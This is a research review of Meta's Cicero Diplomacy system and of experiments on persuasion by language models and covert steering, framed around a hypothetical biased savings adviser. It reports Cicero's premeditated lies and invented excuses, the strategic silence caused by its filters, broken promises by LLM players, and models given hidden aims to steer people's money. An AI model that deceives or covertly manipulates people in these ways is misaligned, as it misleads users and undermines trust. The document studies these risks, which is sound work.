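τ(orders) × exp(expected score of the orders / λ)

Suppose the imitation model gives England a 90 per cent chance of withdrawing as promised and a 10 per cent chance of attacking, and England's expected score is 0.10 if it withdraws and 0.14 if it attacks. piKL then puts the chance of an attack at 14 per cent when λ is 0.1 and 86 per cent when λ is 0.01. The planner repeats the calculation for each player against the others' latest policies and averages the results until they settle. Its estimates of expected score come from games it played against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play.

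Cicero then picks its own orders. It chooses the set with the highest value of

expected score + λ × log τ(orders)

Because τ depends on the conversation, a promise by Cicero raises the value the planner assigns to the promised orders. But λ is only 0.003 here. If the imitation model considers the promised orders a hundred times as likely as a betrayal, they get an advantage of 0.003 × log(100), or about 0.014, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1. The planner would choose the betrayal if it improved the expected score by more than that. Bakhtin and colleagues kept λ small at this step so that Cicero could depart from typical human moves when those were poor.

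The planner passes its decision to the language interface as an "intent", a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it is talking to. Cicero's orders are the ones it currently plans to give. For the other player, the planner selects the orders that are best for Cicero from those the player is likely to give or would benefit from. The interface therefore tends to make proposals that people can accept, but the purpose of these proposals comes from the planner's objective, one of the four possible origins of a hidden aim. An intent also covers later turns, and the orders for those turns come from a model that imitates people instead of from the planner.

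The interface, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, writes candidate messages from the intent, the board and the conversation. To train it, Meta used a separate model to label each message in the human games with the orders it implied. That separate model had learned only from exchanges in which the players seemed to be telling the truth about their orders. Experts rated unfiltered messages for 126 game situations and found 93 per cent consistent with the plan, compared with 76 per cent for a language model that received neither the intent nor the board.

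Several filters then remove candidate messages. One set of classifiers screens for nonsense. Another filter drops messages that make the planned orders seem less likely, and in a test it caught 65 per cent of the messages that contradicted the plan. A value filter estimates how each message would change the other players' moves and drops those that would lower Cicero's expected score. Meta added it because an accurate message can reveal to an enemy where Cicero plans to attack.

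One exchange in the paper shows the whole sequence. Cicero, playing England, suggests that it and France both try to enter the English Channel, so that they block each other. France refuses because it needs its fleet in the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. The planner runs again and produces a new intent, in which England's fleet goes from London to the North Sea and France's from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic. The interface uses this intent to write, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then." The filters check that the sentence fits the planned move and that telling France about it does no harm.

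The planner runs again whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn Cicero plays the latest plan. A partner's messages can change that plan, within limits. In another example, Cicero as France offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies off the coast. If England agrees only if France leaves Kiel and Holland, Cicero still withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because leaving would expose it to attack.

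### Forty games against people

Meta entered Cicero in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It played 40 games against 82 people, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and sent 5,277 messages. It scored 25.8 per cent on average, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

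The website told users that it took part in AI research, but Meta did not tell players that a particular opponent was a machine until the study ended. From their messages during the games, no player seemed to have noticed, although one voiced a suspicion afterwards. The short turns probably helped Cicero pass as human, since people in a hurry also write careless messages.

These results show that the whole system played well, but not how much of its success came from talking, because Meta did not enter a silent version in the same league.

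### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled the dialogue to make Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They meant that its messages reflected the orders it planned at the time, though they acknowledged that some messages contradicted its plans. One of them, Mike Lewis, went further and said that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally.

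In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed after reading the game transcripts. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. They call this premeditated deception because Cicero had arranged the attack before it reassured England, so a change of mind can't explain what it did.

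They also describe ordinary betrayals, in which Cicero broke agreements it had made. In an odder case, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Meta's test is whether a message matches Cicero's plan when it is sent. Park and colleagues ask whether a system regularly causes false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions of its own. A promise that matched the plan when sent but was later broken can pass Meta's test and still be part of a deceptive pattern. Cicero's assurance to England seems to fail both tests.

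Cicero's design suggests how such messages got through. An intent is a list of orders, so it can't represent a conditional promise to defend England or a claim about a girlfriend, and the filter that compared messages with intents probably had little to check in either case. The interface had learned from human players, who make false promises and invent excuses. This would explain the messages even if the planning program hadn't planned any deception, but England would have been misled just as badly.

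*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise attributes Cicero's deception to its situation rather than to its designers' aims. Meta tried to exclude deceptive training data, but it had Cicero pursue a goal through conversation in a game where revealing hostile plans puts players at a disadvantage. The selected transcripts show that Cicero sometimes deceived people, but finding out how often would require a count over many games.

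### Messages that were true when sent

Cicero could also mislead a player even if every message it sent matched its plan at the time. Suppose Cicero is playing France and tells England early in a turn that it will withdraw its fleet, which is its plan at that point. England relies on the promise and moves its own ships north. Germany then proposes a joint attack on England. The planner runs again, gives the attack a higher value and changes Cicero's orders, while England still believes the earlier message.

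An honest partner would now warn England, but Cicero's value filter could block such a warning. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, describes how this happened in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). Once Cicero had decided to act against a player, the interface generated candidate messages that were honest about the plan. The filter rejected all of them as bad for Cicero, so Cicero stopped writing to that player.

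According to Zijlstra, Cicero would often open the next round with an apology, saying it would have changed its orders if it had seen the player's message in time. He thinks it learned this from people, who tend to say such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player. Victims often forgave the move as a mistake and kept cooperating, but by then Cicero held the better position.

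The silence came from two reasonable design choices. One kept messages consistent with the plan, and the other kept the interface from revealing it. As a result, Cicero told the truth when that was useful and otherwise said nothing. A reviewer who compared each message with the plan at the time of sending would have missed the false belief, because it arose after the last message.

A commitment that binds the planner would close part of this gap. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave Diplomacy programs a protocol for making binding contracts on joint plans. Ordinary Diplomacy has no such contracts, and Cicero's planner could abandon anything the interface had said.

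### Strategy or persuasion?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues measured how much Cicero's talk contributed to its success. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The games took more than 200 human-player hours and produced 27,665 messages. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these people knew they were playing against a machine, but not which opponents it controlled.

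The researchers needed to compare words with moves. People entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation, and for Cicero the researchers used the planner's intents. A program then translated each message into a structured record of the moves it mentioned. If a player committed to a move and it was absent from her final orders, the message counted as a broken commitment:

broken commitment = 1 if promised move ∉ final orders, otherwise 0

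Persuasion occurred when a player suggested a move that was not in the listener's original plan and the listener then made it.

| | Cicero to people | People to people | People to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% | 8.6% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it was about half as successful as human players at persuading others, and it broke its commitments less often. However, the detector for broken commitments was unreliable. Only about half of the cases it flagged were real, and it missed 29 per cent of the real ones. It also looked for specific moves, so it could not detect a betrayed alliance or a deception built up over a long conversation. By comparison, 81 per cent of the cases flagged by the persuasion detector were correct.

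Participants suspected Cicero more than these counts justify. They marked 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. They also lied to it more often, in about 5 per cent of their messages to it and 2 per cent of those to each other. By the end of a game they could usually tell which opponents were machines. Some of Cicero's weakness at persuasion may therefore come from players' distrust of an opponent they knew was a machine, which did not arise in Meta's league.

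In another experiment, copies of Cicero played 180 games without any human players. Three players could communicate and four could not. Some communicating players used full natural language, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best of these arrangements gained only 0.2 supply centres over random messages, compared with the 2.8 centres gained by playing France instead of Russia. The uncertainty range for the 0.2 gain was −0.5 to 0.9, so there may have been no gain.

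Jonathan May, one of the researchers, called Cicero's conversation "garbage" in an interview with Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*. He said it repeated things Diplomacy players had said before and did not reflect what Cicero was doing. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Meta's experts that 93 per cent of messages were consistent with the plan, although the experts rated isolated situations and May was describing whole games.

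Cicero evidently won mainly because it chose good moves. It needed some people to accept some proposals, and its planner was good at finding proposals that served Cicero and at using whatever cooperation it got. In hybrid systems generally, then, a language model can serve its planner well even if its conversation is unimpressive.

### Language models that plan for themselves

Cicero needed a separate planner because its language model could not play Diplomacy well. Many general-purpose models still could not in early 2025. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o finished a minimal, single-player version of the game.

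Later that year Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, got ordinary language models to play the full game without special training, mostly by describing the board to them better. Even a model with 24 billion parameters could complete a game. Each model both wrote its messages and chose its orders, with no separate planner to pass it an intent, so researchers had to infer its plans from what it wrote and did.

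The researchers measured reliability by having GPT-4o identify each promise and check it against the next set of orders. Over eight games per model, the average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi K2. Models mostly kept promises to stay neutral, which required little sacrifice, and broke most of their promises to support or join an attack.

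These figures are shares of promises, whereas Cicero's are shares of all messages, most of which promised nothing, so the gap between them does not mean that newer models were fifty times as dishonest. A failure to act also counted as a broken promise, and in the team's main benchmark the game engine rejected 6 to 14 per cent of orders as invalid, so some betrayals may have been mistakes. Repeated runs of the judge agreed only moderately. All the players were machines, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

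The team also tested which kinds of appeal worked. They put one model in the position of Turkey, with every other power hostile, and told it to win the others over by a specified method. Lies and sincere apologies succeeded more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A command that pretended to come from an administrator shifted allegiances the most. All the targets were copies of one small model, Mistral Small, so the experiment is not evidence of how people would respond.

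Researchers have also begun to train models on messages from successful human players. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that people who discussed concrete moves, built rapport or apologised tended to gain more supply centres in the same year. The correlations were modest (0.13 to 0.24), and players in strong positions may have had more to talk about. The team then trained language models on 18,420 messages from turns in which the human player had gained ground, and the models' style became more like that of people. They did not test whether this helped the models win games. The training messages were selected by what happened after people read them, with no separate score for honesty.

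Work on negotiation has also moved beyond board games. *TradeWar* (2026) has language models bargain over trade in a simplified, anonymised setting, and warns that methods for improving strategic persuasion could be misused in real economic or diplomatic talks. A planner can also help the other negotiator, as in *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which uses Cicero's own estimates of expected score to identify proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

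### From an opponent to an assistant

Diplomacy players expect lies and accept them as part of the game, but a client of the savings adviser does not, and she has no reason to treat the adviser as a rival. How often Cicero broke its promises is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would mislead its user.

The game may have kept Cicero more honest than some assistants would be. Zijlstra says Cicero had a strategic reason to tell the truth, because each lie makes the other player less likely to trust it again. In Diplomacy, players discover a broken promise within minutes, when everyone's orders are revealed. A savings client may take years to discover that a recommendation was bad for her, so an adviser optimised for sales would risk much less by misleading her.

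*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of Cicero as an assistant. Cicero suggested moves and messages to human players, based on what they intended to do. Over a dozen games, the advice helped novices compete with experienced players, and reading it could help even those who did not follow it. The same planning ability served users once their intentions guided it. Meta had hoped for something similar, agents that could negotiate on people's behalf.

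An assistant with no rival to beat could still mislead people the way Cicero did. Suppose the savings adviser tells a client on Monday that it will keep half her money in the savings account, which is the optimiser's plan at the time. On Wednesday the bank's commission on the share fund goes up, and the optimiser moves that money into the fund. If the bank also filters messages by whether they keep clients invested, the filter may block the notice telling her about the change. When her money moves, a check for this failure has to compare the current plan with what she still believes.

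## Experiments on how conversation with a language model changes opinions

Cicero persuaded people about half as often as human players did. General-purpose language models have since done much better, changing political opinions in large experiments more than campaign advertisements do and more than champion debaters arguing by text. Most of these models worked without a planner or optimiser, so the results mainly show the effect of conversation alone.

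### The standard design

Researchers ask volunteers to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree with a statement, usually a proposed policy. They then randomly assign each volunteer either to talk with a model instructed to persuade them or to a control group. Afterwards, the volunteers rate the statement again. Some researchers also follow up weeks or months later.

The control group is necessary because people's answers drift even when nobody argues with them. Researchers estimate the effect with an equation of roughly this form:

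second rating = a + b × first rating + effect × T

T is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for the control group. Including the first rating accounts for large differences in people's starting opinions, which makes small effects easier to detect.

Three studies provide most of the evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. It mainly compared people whose chatbots had argued for opposing candidates. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models to human persuaders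 in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Its control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

### How far opinions move, and for how long

The average persuasive conversation in the 2025 UK study moved opinions by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

Effects were smaller in the US election than in Canada and Poland. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump, and that the average movement in Canada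 and Poland was about ten points. Lin and colleagues also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effects again reached double digits. One plausible reason is that Americans had already heard a great deal about Harris and Trump. If so, a savings client who knows little about funds may be easier to persuade than a voter in a presidential election.

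The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. In Canada, people who had talked to the pro-Carney chatbot were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose Carney than people who had talked to the pro-Poilievre one. That gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. Among people who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot, support for him rose by 5.0 points during the conversation.

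Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, directly compared chatbots with a campaign video. The video raised the share of people who supported lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with four models raised it by an average of 20.3 points. But the video lasted at most a minute, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

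Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study is the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. Randomly chosen volunteers moved opinions by 4.7 points. Professional canvassers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations each, moved them by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved them by 8.3, after choosing the issues themselves and spending about eight paid hours on research. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

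The researchers also tested whether the AI could change what people did with money. After a conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 6.6 pence. This result is the closest to the case of the savings adviser, although people have little reason to resist persuasion when deciding about £1.

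Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 UK study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the US election experiment. In one of the two trials in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), a chatbot reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect.

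A change of 1.9 points is small, but it came from conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. A client might talk to her savings adviser every month, and these experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Quantity of information

The 2025 UK study gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. The basic version told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to use stories, appeal to the person's moral values, draw out their views before arguing, or supply plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic version. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the person's views were both less persuasive than the basic version.

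Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in effects across all conditions. In 2026 they found a similar pattern among human persuaders, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Most of the human persuaders relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions, and they did no better than those who relied on facts.

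Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, the ordinary pro-Poilievre chatbot raised his support by 7.2 percentage points, and the version without facts raised it by 2.5. They found no clear difference in vote choice for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. When Chen and colleagues copied the instruction from the 2025 UK study, it reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4, the effect was 19.2 points with the instruction and 18.5 without it, a difference too small to tell which was more persuasive. Researchers have also not directly controlled how many claims a model makes. An instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone or the order of its arguments, so a correlation between the number of claims and persuasion does not prove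 that the claims caused the persuasion.

### Speed and length of replies

The AI in the 2026 study made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, far more than a person can type in 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a test that limited the AI to a debater's writing speed.

They delayed its replies by an average of 92 seconds and limited their length. Controlling the length took some care, because models followed instructions about word counts only loosely. The researchers corrected for this by setting a new target each day:

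next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. Suppose E is 51 words and M is 60 words after 40 per cent of the conversations. The model's target for the remaining conversations is then (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words, which would bring its overall average down to 51.

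In the same experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching. A coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion and what the AI would have written at any point.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
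|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

The difference between the limited AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.7 to 1.6. Coaching had no statistically clear effect on the debaters' results.

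The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by only six or seven. This fits the view that the AI persuades by supplying information.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. With coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies a total of between four and five. They were as persuasive as an AI that made about 12, so apparently their claims were better chosen or something else in their messages helped. The comparison may also have disadvantaged the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

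Slowing and shortening the AI's replies removed about 30 per cent of its effect, leaving it as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The researchers made both changes together, so the test cannot show which one mattered. A deployer could easily shorten replies, but few users would wait a minute and a half for each one.

### Personalisation

Many writers have feared that AI would persuade people by exploiting what it knows about them. The 2025 UK study tested this in three ways. The researchers gave some models each participant's initial rating and reasons for it. They trained others on conversations labelled with participants' age, gender, education and politics, among other details. They also used the same details to choose among possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

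Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In Poland, removing personalisation made no clear difference to which candidate people chose, but it reduced the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot's effect on how likely his supporters said they were to vote by 5.2 points. According to a review of earlier work in *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025), Matz and others reported in 2024 that personalised messages written by ChatGPT were significantly more persuasive than non-personalised ones.

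The studies may disagree partly because they define personalisation differently. In a conversation, a person reveals her concerns as she replies, and even a model with no advance information can respond to them. The 2025 UK study therefore measured how much advance information about the person adds to a conversation that already adapts to her. The conversation itself made a much larger difference than the advance information did. In conversation, GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than in a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more. But Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction, so the size of the advantage probably depends on the model and the set-up.

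These experiments personalised conversations using demographic and political details. A bank knows its client's balance, her debts and when she plans to buy a house, which are directly relevant to her decisions about saving. The small effect of personalisation in politics is therefore weak evidence that personalisation would have little effect in savings advice.

### Model size and training for persuasion

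Larger models tend to be more persuasive. In the 2025 UK study, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a further 1.6 points of persuasion. The pattern was clear among open models that the researchers had prepared for conversation in the same way, but not among commercial models, whose developers had each used their own methods.

The later stages of training, which shape how a model responds, can affect its persuasiveness more than its size does. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are both probably much larger.

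Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Training some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from an earlier experiment produced no significant gain. They got better results by using 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would move the person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

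Using a reward model to pick the best of 12 replies raised the persuasiveness of the open models by 2.3 points. A model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the replies vary less in how persuasive they are. If the replies' persuasiveness followed a bell curve and the reward model predicted it perfectly, the best of 12 would on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so a smaller standard deviation would mean a smaller gain.

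In 2023, *Artificial Influence* described this kind of selection as a possibility. In a hybrid system, the reward model would be another back-end module, which a deployer could add without retraining the language interface or changing its instructions. Someone who inspected only the interface and its instructions would therefore not find the hidden aim.

### Modelling the listener's mind

A skilled human persuader often works out what the other person believes and wants, then decides what to tell them. This uses theory of mind, the ability to understand people in terms of their beliefs and desires. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model needs to plan this way to persuade.

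In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. The persuader knows everything about the proposals, and the target doesn't know four of the nine relevant facts. The researchers arranged the facts so that the target initially prefers a proposal the persuader doesn't want. If she learned everything, she would switch to the other proposal the persuader doesn't want. To win, the persuader has to reveal some facts and withhold others.

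In an invented version with three funds, the client gives each fund one point for each good feature, subtracts one for each bad feature and counts unknown features as zero. The adviser wants her to buy fund A.

| Fund | Client's score at the start | After hearing two selected facts | If she knew everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The adviser mentions a hidden advantage of fund A and a hidden drawback of fund C. Both statements are true, and the client switches from C to A. She would have chosen B if the adviser had also mentioned B's two hidden advantages.

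In the first experiment, the target of persuasion was a program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, did very well when it could see the target's information and preferences. When it had to find these out by asking questions, it did no better than chance. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions.

When people replaced the program as targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, whether the targets acted out assigned preferences or used their own. Its advantage was statistically clear only in the versions where o3 could see the target's knowledge and preferences. Because o3 had shown no sign that it could plan around hidden beliefs, Moore and colleagues conclude that it persuaded people in other ways, such as through rhetoric. They did not test newer models, which may be better at asking the right questions.

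A hybrid system could supply the information that o3 failed to gather. The savings adviser receives a record of the client's attitude to risk and can check which facts it has already told her, so it works in conditions close to those in which o3 did best. A safety test only for sophisticated reasoning about the client's mind could pass a very persuasive interface.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 UK study, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

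The instruction to use facts reduced the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it reduced the share from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 in another. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across all conversations.

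Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to keep producing facts may make more false claims because it runs short of reliable ones.

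Greater persuasiveness does not always come with lower accuracy. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. In the earlier study, training the open models to imitate successful conversations also made them 4.9 points more accurate, but not more persuasive.

The reward model's effect on accuracy supports part of the theoretical argument about selection. Its developers scored replies only on how far they moved opinions, and the replies became slightly less accurate even though nobody had asked for false claims. A bank that selected its adviser's replies by the sales they produced could cause the same problem unless it also scored them for accuracy.

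Telling a chatbot to be truthful may not stop it from making inaccurate claims. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to facts, yet Vargiu and Nai report that the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, across countries and models. An interface can therefore be less reliable on one side of a question than on the other, even if nobody instructed it to mislead.

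### Paid volunteers and open persuasion

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments. In the 2025 UK study, participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, yet they stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. But they had signed up for a survey, and people who would never do so may react differently. People outside an experiment also may not spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy.

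This objection is weaker for a language interface. A client opens her savings adviser because she needs something from it, so she will probably read what it writes. The interface may also be her only source of information about the fund, whereas voters also hear from rival campaigns, friends and newspapers.

Most participants also knew, or could guess, that their conversation partner was trying to persuade them. According to Nature Asia (2025), the people in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to do so. Participants in the 2026 study were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but the model still argued openly for one position. The bank's client, by contrast, expects help and does not know that the adviser has instructions to favour the share fund, so she might be less guarded than a voter in a debate. But her own money is at stake, which might make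 her more careful than someone moving a slider on a screen. Experiments in which the model argues openly cannot show which effect is stronger.

Participants might also have changed their ratings to please the researchers. The results months later make this unlikely to explain the whole effect, since few people would remember which answer the researchers had expected. The £1 donations are also evidence against this explanation, because people had to give up money to make them.

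### Many facts, some of them false

A model that persuades with dozens of factual claims, some of them false, is hard to classify as using either rational persuasion or manipulation.

In many ways, these conversations resemble rational persuasion. The models gave evidence, most of it accurate, and people said they had learned from it. Facts worked better than stories or appeals to moral values. Akbulut and colleagues count eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, but making a long series of relevant claims is not one of them. A model could therefore have a propensity score of zero and still be highly persuasive.

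But rational persuasion also requires reasons that people can examine. The AI in the 2026 study produced nearly 300 words in less than a second and made more than two checkable claims per minute of conversation. The share of its claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. El-Sayed and colleagues don't count arguments as rational persuasion if the listener cannot follow them, and making more claims than anyone could check in the time available seems close to making an argument nobody can follow.

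Argyle adds in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that good political judgement depends on reliable information about many positions. The models in these experiments argued for only one. A conversation can therefore contain only true statements and still leave a person with a distorted picture, as in the example of the three funds.

Whether using many claims to persuade someone counts as manipulation depends on why it works. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations, which their data cannot distinguish. Each claim may strengthen the case a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them. The third explanation comes closest to describing persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, while the first two are compatible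 with careful thought.

The follow-up survey is weak evidence that the AI did not simply overwhelm its listeners. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if the AI had overwhelmed them, its effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders. The AI kept 14 per cent of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5 per cent, but the human figure is too uncertain to conclude much from the difference.

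In a more direct test, researchers would tell participants afterwards which claims were false and ask for their opinions again. Participants who had weighed the claims should move back toward their original opinions if the false ones had mattered to them. If they had been impressed mainly by the number of claims, learning that a few were false might change their opinions very little.

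## Experiments on advice and information given with a hidden aim or bias

The models in the political experiments argued openly for one side, but the bank's client does not know that her savings adviser favours a fund. Several teams have studied situations like hers by giving a model a hidden aim and letting people consult it about investments, purchases, health or personal problems.

### Two funds and a covert goal

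The largest of these experiments closely resembles the savings adviser case. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 participants in total. In the financial studies, the researchers told participants that they were testing an AI investment platform. Each participant divided an imaginary £1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, between a stable fund and a riskier one with higher potential returns, talked with the model for at least five exchanges, and then divided the money again.

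The model's covert goal was to move money into one of the two funds. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, the researchers gave it that goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. In the "explicit steering" condition, they told it to pursue the goal with specific manipulative techniques. Instead of talking to the model, the control group read cards with analysts' arguments that were selected to favour one fund.

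The other studies followed the same plan. In the policy studies, people learned about a proposal such as police use of live facial recognition. In the health studies, they compared two supplements, such as a fast-acting sleep aid that could leave them groggy and a slower, gentler one.

The researchers counted a change in belief if someone crossed the midpoint to the model's side. They also counted people who started neutral or in agreement with the model as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale. Someone who started with 60 per cent in the risky fund, for example, had to reach 80 per cent.

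Each study also asked people to give up money. In finance, participants could keep a small bonus (£1 in the UK) or stake it on the division they had just chosen, where it could double, stay the same or halve. In the policy studies, they could donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group, and in the health studies they could exchange part of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement.

The table gives the percentage of people who showed each outcome, calculated from the study's counts, with odds ratios against the cards in brackets.

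| Outcome | Cards | Hidden aim only | Hidden aim and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
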